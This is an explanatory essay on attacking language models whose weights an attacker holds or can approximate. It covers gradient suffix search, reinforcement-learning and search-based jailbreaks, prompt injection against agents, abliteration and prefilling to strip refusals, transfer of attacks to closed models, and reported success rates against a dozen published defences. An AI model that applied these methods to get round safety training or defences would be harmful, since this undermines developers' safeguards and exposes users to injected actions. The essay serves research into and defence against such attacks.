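# Security when attackers hold exact copies of an AI model and can query them without limit

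## What it means to hold a copy of the target

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the same model. Unlike someone trying to trick a bank clerk, an attacker who wants to trick an AI system into leaking a secret or doing damage can often get a copy of the target model, or a similar one, and work out the trick in advance.

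### One file, many instances

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how large such a file can be. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion weights. The file fits on an external hard drive, but running the model takes a good deal of specialised hardware. Seven companies were already selling access to the model when Willison wrote.

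Kimi K3 is an open-weights model, meaning that Moonshot published its weights file and anyone can download and run it. Closed models such as Claude stay on servers that their developers control, but they are files too. In 2024 some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied in a statement Willison reposted that tens of thousands of identical servers all load one file, which never changes, from "a frozen pristine copy". The servers can share a file because running a model only reads the weights, whereas training changes them. Each server's weights therefore stay the same however many questions it answers.

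An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task. Instances of the same model differ in the text they receive, which includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, and any documents or web pages the task involves. They can also differ by chance, because at each step the model gives every possible next word a probability and the software then picks a word. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%. At a temperature of one, the answer is "no" three times in ten, and at zero it is always "yes". An exact copy of a target is one with the same weights, so the same input and random draws give the same output.

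Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a "single" AI agent (a system that uses a model to carry out tasks) is often several instances of several models. An attacker who holds a copy of only one of those models has only part of the target.

An attacker can't get an exact copy of a closed model unless someone steals the weights. The nearest substitute is an open model of similar ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag of each open model from the day a public closed model first reached its score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the gap at under a year and shrinking, but Raschka's figures for the lag at release don't fall steadily: 71 days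 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 95 for Kimi K3. Two models with equal scores may still have different weaknesses.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attackers try to get two different things out of a model. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. Prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads, which makes it act against its user. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's email might forward private files because a message instructed it to. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attack defeats, which are the developer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. The victim of an injection is usually a particular person, who may have done nothing unusual.

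In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of these weaknesses to the fact that a language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as one run of text. Nothing in the format distinguishes the user's request from, for example, an email the model has been given to read. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a flaw in which a database runs commands that an attacker typed into a form field.

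### Five advantages

Discussions of copied models tend to lump together several advantages that an attacker can have separately.

An attacker who holds a copy of the model can practice attacks where nobody is watching. When a company runs the model, it can log what users send, notice patterns of abuse and close accounts. With open weights, it can do none of this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer can neither monitor use nor trace abuse back to its source. An attacker can therefore fail a thousand times on a private machine and then send the real target a single message.

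An attacker with the weights can also inspect every intermediate value the model computes between input and output, whereas someone deceiving a person can observe only that person's face, voice and words. With this access, the attacker can compute gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output, and use them to choose which changes to try.

An attacker with a copy can also reset it. A model's memory of a conversation is the text of that conversation, so an attacker who deletes the last few lines has a model that never saw them. This often works on closed services too. Anthropic tells developers that its service is stateless, so the caller sends the whole conversation again with every request. *Messages examples*, an older version of the same documentation, added that earlier turns need not have come from Claude, so a caller could also write the model's earlier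 replies. There are now some limits. If the caller has changed an earlier message, Anthropic's service can reject or drop the model's stored reasoning, and OpenAI has changed how GPT-6.2 preserves reasoning when a caller edits the start of a conversation. A caller can still start a new conversation, and the model will not be warier because of the first attempt, as a person would be.

A target that forgets everything may still charge for each attempt or cut the attacker off, so unlimited retries are a separate advantage. One well-known automated attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, according to Nasr and colleagues, or 256,000 queries to tune a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A person targeted over the phone would hang up after a few tries or call the police, but an attacker running the model on their own hardware is limited only by computing time. Similarly, a thief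 with a stolen password file can guess far faster than one at a login page.

Finally, an attacker can reuse a successful input. An input that works on one instance should work on others with the same weights, including those in other products, though the surrounding text and random sampling can change the result. People, by contrast, differ in what they know and whom they trust, so a lie that fooled one person may not fool the next. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie many applications, a flaw in one model can cause failures in many places at once. A company that hosts its own model can fix the flaw for every user, but a fix to an open model reaches only those who choose to install it.

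### Levels of access

Few attackers have all five advantages. Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box access, where the attacker sees the weights and internal values, from two kinds of black-box access, where the attacker sees only outputs. In one kind, the attacker sees the probabilities of possible next words, and in the other, only the finished text. NIST also counts attackers who never query the model but can change a document or web page that it will read.

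| What the attacker has | Private practice | Inspection of internals | Reset | Unlimited retries | Reuse against every instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded or stolen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the price of computing | Yes, where the weights are the same |
| A service that returns word probabilities | No | No, but the probabilities give hints | Mostly | No: fees, limits and bans | Yes, until the provider reacts |
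| A service that returns only text | No | No | Mostly | No: fees, limits and bans | Yes, until the provider reacts |
| Only the chance to plant content an AI agent will read | No | No | No | No: one try each time an agent reads it | Yes, if many agents read it |

The two middle rows look alike, but probabilities help an attacker a lot. A refusal in plain text looks the same whether or not the model came close to complying. Probabilities can show how close it came, so the attacker learns something from each failure. Some providers withhold them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted an error message saying that the service does not return them for reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering), though the user still got some from GPT-5.1.

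The bottom row is the weakest position on its own, but an attacker can combine levels. Someone whose only access to an agent is through a planted web page may be able to open an account with the company whose model runs the agent, and test the page there first. If the agent runs on open weights, the attacker can download them and practise in private with all five advantages. The risk therefore depends on the best access the attacker can get to the model anywhere, which the agent's operator may not control.

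Research cited by NIST found that an attacker cannot reconstruct a closed model's exact weights by querying it, and that even building a different model with the same behaviour is computationally prohibitive in general. Attackers usually practise on a surrogate, a different but similar model, and hope for transfer, meaning that an attack developed on one model also succeeds on another.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats access as a spectrum, from systems that a company keeps for internal use to full public release. It places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become downloadable, after which the developer cannot take the model back.

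### Why security researchers assume a strong attacker

Researchers often judge a defence against an attacker who has the model's weights, even though most attackers of a closed model do not. The habit comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system, as long as the key stayed secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system." The principle is practical because many people have to know a design, so it tends to leak, and replacing it is slow and expensive, whereas a key is short and its owners can change it quickly.

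A language model doesn't divide neatly into a design and a secret key. The weights are like the design, since they are large and expensive to replace, and for open models they are already public. But an ordinary model has nothing that works like a key. The closest thing is the system prompt, which an operator can keep secret and change at will, but the model's safety training doesn't depend on the prompt staying secret, and NIST lists prompt extraction as a type of attack in its own right. So once attackers know the design, the defence may have no secret left to depend on.

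The record of published defences is another reason to be strict. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks, which are designed and tuned against the particular defence in place. The reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep a model on its user's task by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of old attacks had success rates as low as 1% against them, while an automated search aimed at the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Testing with old attacks showed only whether the defences stopped those attacks, which is much easier than stopping attacks designed against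 them.

One objection is that real attackers have limited budgets. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind, and a defence that makes an attack a hundred times more expensive may be well worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on how much computation an attack takes, as it does in cryptography, but they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break it in a day. That seems right as a test of whether a defence works at all, but it is little help in predicting how often anyone will bother to break it. The objection is weaker for open weights, because anyone who downloads the file has full access.

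### The copy as practice range and as prize

An attacker may want a copy for either of two purposes, and they call for different defences.

In one case, the attacker uses the copy to prepare an attack on somebody else's system, perhaps a company's email agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may use open models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, where direct searches are harder because providers monitor and control use. All five advantages matter in this case, and so do defences at the real target, such as limits on the number of queries.

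In the other case, the attacker wants the model's own help, for example in writing malicious software, and has no second system to break into. An attacker who has the weights may not need a jailbreak. Further training on a modest set of examples (fine-tuning) can remove a model's refusals, and any separate filter that came with the model is easy to switch off. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Once one person has altered a model, many others can use it, because the altered file is as easy to copy as the original. But Tse and colleagues write that the largest open models take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that, at the frontier, the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Query limits and account bans don't stop these attackers,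 because they run the model on their own machines.

The two purposes combine when an attacker wants help from a closed model that is better than any model they could download. The attacker can practise on an open model, hoping to find a jailbreak that also works on the closed one. By Raschka's measure, a successful attacker would gain access to a model about three months ahead of the best open ones.

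## Searching for attacks on a private copy

An attacker with a copy of the target model can automate much of the search for inputs that work. Nasr and colleagues describe this search as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each one came to the goal, selects the best, and updates the method for generating new ones.

Even when every attempt fails, the attacker can score each one by the probability the model gave to the answer they wanted. Some services hide these probabilities, but anyone running a copy can see them.

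The loop takes four forms, which differ in who or what proposes the attacks. In gradient search, the attacker uses the model's weights to calculate which word changes look promising. In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks, and training updates its weights to favor those that score well. Nasr and colleagues gave this second model five tries per session and ran 32 sessions for each attack goal. In their version of the third form, search, a language model with fixed weights wrote eight candidates at a time. They showed it a selection of past attempts, each scored out of ten by a critic model, and asked it for something better. In the fourth form, people write the attacks themselves and think about the results before trying again.

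### Gradient search

Of the four, only gradient search needs the weights. The best-known version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tried on the small open models of that year. It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, chosen to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. A model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to answer. The attack tracks its progress with a number called the loss, which it tries to make as small as possible:

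loss = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

If the model gives the agreeing opening a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6. At 50% it is about 0.7.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token of a 20-token suffix, and testing them all would take too long. The attack instead uses the gradient, which estimates in a single calculation how much each swap would lower the loss. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, picks 512 of the resulting swaps at random, runs the model on each to find its true loss, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. Then it repeats the process from the new suffix. The published runs took 500 steps, so each suffix required 256,000 evaluations.

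The search produced a working suffix for 99 of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot of the time, and for 56 of 100 on Meta's Llama 2 7B. Zou and colleagues also tuned a single suffix on 25 requests. It worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84% to Llama 2, so the attacker didn't have to repeat the search for each request.

Similar methods had worked more reliably on image classifiers for years. A gradient accurately predicts the effect of a very small change, such as brightening a pixel slightly. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, because an attacker has to swap one whole token for another. The gradient therefore only roughly predicts the effect of a swap, so the attack has to test hundreds of swaps at each step.

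Gradient-based attacks have other drawbacks. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) points out that gradients depend on how a particular model splits text into tokens, which makes it awkward to attack several different models at once. The suffixes also tend to be meaningless strings, according to *Silencing the Guardrails* (2026).

Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and recommend attacks that work on the text directly. But they tried a gradient attack on only one of their 12 defences, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Their judgment seems to rest more on the field's experience that such attacks are slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune than on their own comparison.

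### Twelve defences and a contest

The 12 defences in the study, which dates from October 2025, work in four ways.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markings keep the model on its task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, over 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, every case tried; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
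| Filtering | A separate model checks what goes in or comes out | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, over 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden test shows whether the input has taken over the model | Data Sentinel, every case tried; MELON, 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MetaSecAlign's developers had tested it with a fixed set of attacks and reported a success rate of only 2%. Knowing the design helped the attacker against MELON, a defense that runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action again, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text. The search got past MELON 76% of the time with no information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with a full description.

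The search attack's success also depended on the underlying model. It beat most defences more than 80% of the time when they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5 Mini it succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence, and 75% of the time with no defence at all. Nasr and colleagues stopped the search after 800 tries and expect that more tries would have raised these figures. Some defences also made the models less useful. With Protect AI's filter in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

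As a group, people did better than the programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which contestants tried to plant text that would make an AI agent carry out an instruction its user hadn't given. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours people because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the program had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%, and two others who attempted them all did worse than the program.

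Most of the contestants' attempts failed. About one submission in 250 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON when the model reasoned before answering. The organisers wanted people to keep trying, but a company that saw hundreds of failed injections from one account would have good reason to close the account.

Work from 2026 confirms that an attack has to be aimed at the defence, but does not confirm that success rates above 90% are normal. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a tool that disguises harmful requests succeeded in at most 0.2% of 50,000 attempts. A tree search, which adapts its prompts to the model's replies, succeeded 5.02% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 8.75% against Fable 5.1. The study attributes most of the increase between versions to the newer one refusing fewer requests to begin with. These are closed models, so nobody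 outside Anthropic could have practised on an exact copy.

Some defences don't depend on the model recognising an attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attacker that reruns its loop whenever the defender changes something, including by training a filter on its earlier attacks. CaMeL and ROPE, the defences that resisted it best, restrict where an agent may get the details of an action. For example, an agent might accept an email address from its user but not from a web page. Practising on a copy should help an attacker less against these defences, because rewording text doesn't change where it came from. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defences out of their tests because the attack would have failed by design in most of their scenarios. They also warn that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

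### What the weights add to the trials

The attacks that broke 11 of the 12 defences used no gradients. The search attack needed only the model's outputs, and the reinforcement learning attack also used the probabilities of particular words. An attacker with a copy may therefore gain more from unlimited attempts that nobody else sees than from access to the model's internals.

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, give this some support. They trained an attacker model on scored attempts, without using the target's weights, and compared it with gradient search. Each method could get 512 answers from the target for each harmful request. On a model with Circuit Breakers, the trained attacker succeeded on 62% of requests and gradient search on none. On two models hardened by other kinds of training,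 the rates were 55% versus 10% and 57% versus 2%. The gap was smaller on undefended models, and on one Qwen model it was only 87% versus 85%. An automated judge decided which attempts succeeded, and a person who checked a sample found that such judges had overstated success rates by as much as 213%. The trained attacker still outperformed the strongest rival method after a correction for this.

OpenAI suspended the same researchers' account during preliminary experiments, although they had a research grant for this kind of testing. For similar reasons, they did not test Anthropic's models. No provider could have interrupted their experiments on open models.

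Evidence also suggests that gradient attacks had been underperforming. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, that started from 33 published attack algorithms, wrote new variants, tested them on a fixed computing budget and built on the results. The best new method, developed on unrelated models, forced the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign to print a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best older method after automatic tuning. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning published ideas, which suggests that people had not been getting the most out of them. However, making a model print one word is easier than getting an agent to carry out a harmful task, and Nasr and colleagues had already reached a 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign on agent tasks without gradients.

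The better attack method seems to depend on what the developer trained the model to resist. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested a model trained mainly to resist readable attacks. Two methods that write readable prompts succeeded against it 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, while gradient search, which can use any string of tokens, succeeded 25.3% of the time. Against a model hardened in a different way, the readable attacks did better, succeeding 37.2% and 40.3% of the time, compared with 23.4% for gradient search. Gradient search requires the model's weights, so only an attacker who holds them can try both kinds of attack and keep whichever works.

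### A losing pattern in Go

Experiments with the board game Go show how far an attacker can get with a copy of a model but no access to its weights. Go players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could give KataGo's network any position and see which moves it favoured, but it couldn't use the network's weights or gradients. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

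The researchers' first opponent won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without lookahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. Training this opponent took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. They then gave KataGo a rule that blocked the trick, and trained another opponent. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough for KataGo to play well beyond human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware.

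The opponent was a poor Go player, and amateurs could beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

People could use the pattern too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of the opponent's games and then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without any help from a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of the games, and also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Finding the pattern, however, had taken the equivalent of six years of computing on one AI chip, in games that no public server would have hosted.

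KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original opponent soon won almost no games against the new versions, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version, with KataGo again searching 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then examined three ways of defending the program in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

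One defense was to continue the developers' approach of adding known attacks to the training. A retrained opponent won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and, according to *Beyond the Board*, 27% when it searched 65,536. Another opponent found an attack that uses no ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 positions. The developer added both attacks to the training, but a further ring attack then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions.

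Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 positions. A separate opponent, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, in case that design caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of games to a ring attack, even at 65,536 positions.

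The defences made attacks harder to find and often less successful, but did not end them. Any one known attack was easy to stop, but each small variation on the ring was new to the program, even though a human would handle them all in the same way. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be a favourable case for defence, because the attacker can only make legal moves and the defender is already superhuman. Language models accept almost any text, which gives an attacker far more to try. But a Go attacker always knows whether it has won, while someone attacking a language model often has to rely on an unreliable judge of whether the attack worked.

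### Removing refusals from the copy

An attacker who wants help from the copy itself does not need to search for an input that makes it comply. The simplest method is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, agreeing to the request, and lets the model continue. Zou and colleagues' attack used up to 256,000 evaluations to search for an input that would make the model begin its reply this way.

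In abliteration, the attacker compares the model's internal activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, finds the pattern associated with refusal, and edits the weights to remove that pattern. *Silencing the Guardrails* describes a related method that suppresses refusals while the model is running. Fine-tuning takes more work than either because the attacker needs a set of examples and a training run.

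Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights until that fine-tuning has little effect. Self-destructing models are meant to lose their general abilities if someone fine-tunes them for harm. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, argue that such safeguards rest on the mistaken assumption that an attacker has to teach the model the harmful behaviour. Often the model already has the knowledge from its original training, and prefilling or abliteration brings it out. They expect attackers to try these methods before fine-tuning because the methods take so little effort. In their tests, the current safeguards made models safer but did not remove the underlying knowledge.

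Kuo, Smith and Yadav propose Abliteration-Resistant Tuning, which includes abliteration among the attacks used in training. Adding it to existing safeguards made both abliteration and fine-tuning less successful. Given what happened to the 12 defences and to KataGo, an attack designed specifically against this method would be a more telling test.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent models from the Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral families with their predecessors and finds that the newer models are not uniformly harder to abliterate.

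Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. A model that never learned how to make a particular poison can't explain how, even after an attacker removes its refusals. An attacker could still supply the missing information, through fine-tuning or by giving the model documents to read, but would have to find it first. Filtering is less promising against misuse such as hacking, which relies mostly on ordinary programming skills, because removing everything useful to a hacker would also make the model much less useful to programmers.

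The best open models are now good at programming. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue, whereas DeepSeek's R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025, did little work of economic value. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. The gap in scores is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the lag in cyber capabilities is longer, at six to seven months.

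Even so, the open models can already do real damage. Firefox's developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could work backwards from such fixes to create attacks that take control once a user clicks a link. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Someone running GLM 5.3 on their own hardware could do the same without a provider monitoring them.

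## Using an attack found on one model against another

To prepare an attack on a closed model in private, an attacker has to practise on a different model, and how well such attacks transfer varies widely. In 2026, 70% of the best attacks from one search on an open model also worked on GPT-5, while another team's attack did little better against GPT-5 than the same harmful requests with nothing added.

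### Why attacks transfer

Developers train their models on much the same text and for much the same purposes, so models from different companies respond to inputs in similar ways, including some that nobody intended. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, take this to its limit with two simplified models that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside. The first model computes H internal values, φ(x), from an input x and combines them using weights w:

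f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second model scrambles the internal values with a matrix Q, and its output weights undo the scrambling:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Any change to the input therefore affects both models' outputs equally, so an input that fools one also fools the other. Changes to the internal values don't carry over. If an attacker adds δ to them, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. When Q is a random rotation, the second change is as likely to hurt the attacker as to help. Even with the best δ for the first model, the second change is on average only about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the first, or roughly 1.2% for a model with 4,096 internal values.

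Experiments on real models are consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues tuned strings of 80 vectors that are fed directly into a language model in place of words. These strings could jailbreak the model they were tuned for but had almost no effect on others. Text attacks did transfer, but unevenly. The researchers tuned text suffixes on two vision-language models (models that read both images and text) at a time and tried them on 14 others. A single suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another.

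An attacker can develop text or images on a practice model and use them against a target model, but changes to the practice model's internals don't affect the target. Abliteration, for example, removes refusals only from the attacker's own copy.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models. The researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which ones it represented in similar ways. Two models counted as similar if they tended to group the same prompts together. The researchers then tried 10,329 jailbreaks on every model, ten times each. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Because the researchers measured similarity using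 only harmless prompts, the shared weakness seems to come from how the models represent language in general, and not just from similar safety training.

Models can also be related by training. Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a suffix on Vicuna-7B. It succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind the early ChatGPT, but at most 8% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the oldest of the four targets, which may explain some of the difference.

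### What can break an attack that worked on an exact copy

An attacker with an exact copy of the target model doesn't have to guess anything about the model itself, but may not know all the other input it receives or what software the operator runs around it.

The operator's system prompt is often secret. It may forbid what the attacker wants, or change the model's replies enough that an attack tuned without it fails. The attacker can test attacks with many plausible system prompts and keep those that work with most of them, but can't be sure the real one resembles any of them.

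An attack's success also depends on how its text is arranged. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to write fake conversations, including the model's own supposed earlier replies, that lead up to a harmful request. When they sent the same content as one long message, the success rate fell from 90% to 72% on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and from 100% to 62% on the smaller gpt-oss-20B. An attacker who practised with whole conversations would therefore succeed less often against a target that accepts only a single message or document.

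An attacker targeting an AI agent also has to reproduce the agent's tools. An injected instruction to forward a file does nothing if the agent has no access to email, or if its operator requires a person to approve each message. The attacker can't learn from a copy of the model whether either condition applies.

Random sampling can make any single attempt fail, but the attacker can measure an attack's success rate on the copy beforehand. If the attack works on the copy six times in ten, it should work about as often on a target with the same settings and surrounding text.

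Finally, the operator may run a separate filter that the attacker has never seen. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called AGR that succeeded 96.0% of the time against the open model Qwen3-8B, and 71.6% of the time when a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, was in place. Llama Guard 3 is also an open model, so an attacker could add it to the private copy and practise against both, but a provider's unpublished filter is harder to prepare for.

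### Conflicting results from 2026

Studies of transfer to closed models disagree widely, and some don't report how often the target complies with harmful requests without an attack. That rate can be high. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that the open model LLaVA 1.6 complied with 80% of one set of harmful requests before any attack and 88% during their attack. Reporting only the 88% would make the attack look far more effective than it was.

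Cui and colleagues' attack, UltraBreak, is a single image that the attacker sends along with any harmful request. They tuned it on Qwen2-VL-7B. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded 52% of the time on average against five other open models, compared with 6% without the attack. It barely helped against newer closed models. GPT-5 complied with 26% of requests with the attack and 24% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 20% with the attack and 30% without it, so the image may have made Claude more likely to refuse. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 50 requests, which would make the difference for GPT-5 a single request.

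AGR, which uses reinforcement learning to choose among 17 ways for another language model to rewrite a harmful request, did much better. Lin and colleagues took prompts that had worked on Qwen3-8B and sent them to two closed models. The success rates were 64.0% on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They don't report how often these models complied without the attack, but the rate was probably low, because the requests came from AdvBench. Five of the six open models that Cui and colleagues tested complied with fewer than 5% of AdvBench requests when no attack was used.

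*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison, testing attacks developed on Qwen2.5-14B against 45 other models. Averaged over two versions of the search, success rates ranged from 24.0% to 67.7% on open models, 36.2% to 47.5% on Gemini models, 29.5% to 36.3% on OpenAI's and 17.5% to 24.2% on Claude models. Closed models resisted better overall, but several open ones, including Llama 3.2 11B at 24.0%, did as well as OpenAI's or better. The paper gives no baseline for the closed models either.

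Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took the 40 conversations that scored highest against gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to closed models. They counted an attack as successful if it produced at least a nearly complete set of harmful instructions. Of the 40, 28 succeeded against GPT-5, 28 against Gemini 3 Flash and 7 against Claude Opus 4.7.

| Attack | Practice model | Form of the attack | Success on closed models | Without the attack |
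|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO-Attack | Vicuna-7B | Optimised suffix | GPT-3.5 Turbo 82%; GPT-4 Turbo 8%; Gemini 2 Flash 4% | No figure |
| UltraBreak | Qwen2-VL-7B | Optimised image | GPT-5 26%; Claude Sonnet 4.5 20% | 24%; 30% |
| AGR | Qwen3-8B | Readable text | o4-mini 64.0%; Gemini 2.5 Flash 71.3% | No figure |
| JailBound | Qwen2.5-14B | Optimised internal values, converted to text | GPT-5.1 32.9%; Gemini 3 Pro 47.5%; Claude Opus 4.5 17.5% | No figure |
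| ContextualJailbreak | gpt-oss-120B | Readable conversation | GPT-5 70%; Gemini 3 Flash 70%; Claude Opus 4.7 17.5% | No figure |

Much of the disagreement comes from the type of attack. Lin and colleagues also tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which produces meaningless suffixes, with the same practice model and targets. It succeeded 2.0% of the time on o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also succeeded less often than AGR on the practice model, Qwen3-8B (21.3% against 96.0%), but that doesn't explain the whole gap on the closed models. If all these rates cover the same set of requests, about a tenth of the suffixes that worked on Qwen3-8B also worked on the closed models, compared with about 70% of AGR's prompts.

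A likely reason is that a search through meaningless inputs finds quirks of the practice model, whereas a readable story or argument relies on tendencies that most chatbots share, such as staying consistent with the conversation so far. Image attacks may also transfer poorly for another reason. Earlier researchers had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image affects the language part of such a model more like a change to its internal values than like text.

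Tuning an attack too closely to the practice model makes it less effective on other models. When Cui and colleagues let their search alter the image freely, the resulting attack succeeded 90% of the time on the practice model but only 27% on its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they moved, rotated and resized the image at random during the search and penalised fine-grained noise, success fell to 82% on the practice model but rose to 60% on the successor. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with two versions of their search. One searched for the most effective attacks on the practice model, and the other favoured inputs where small changes had a large effect on the model's response. The second version was less effective on the practice model but transferred better to all 45 targets.

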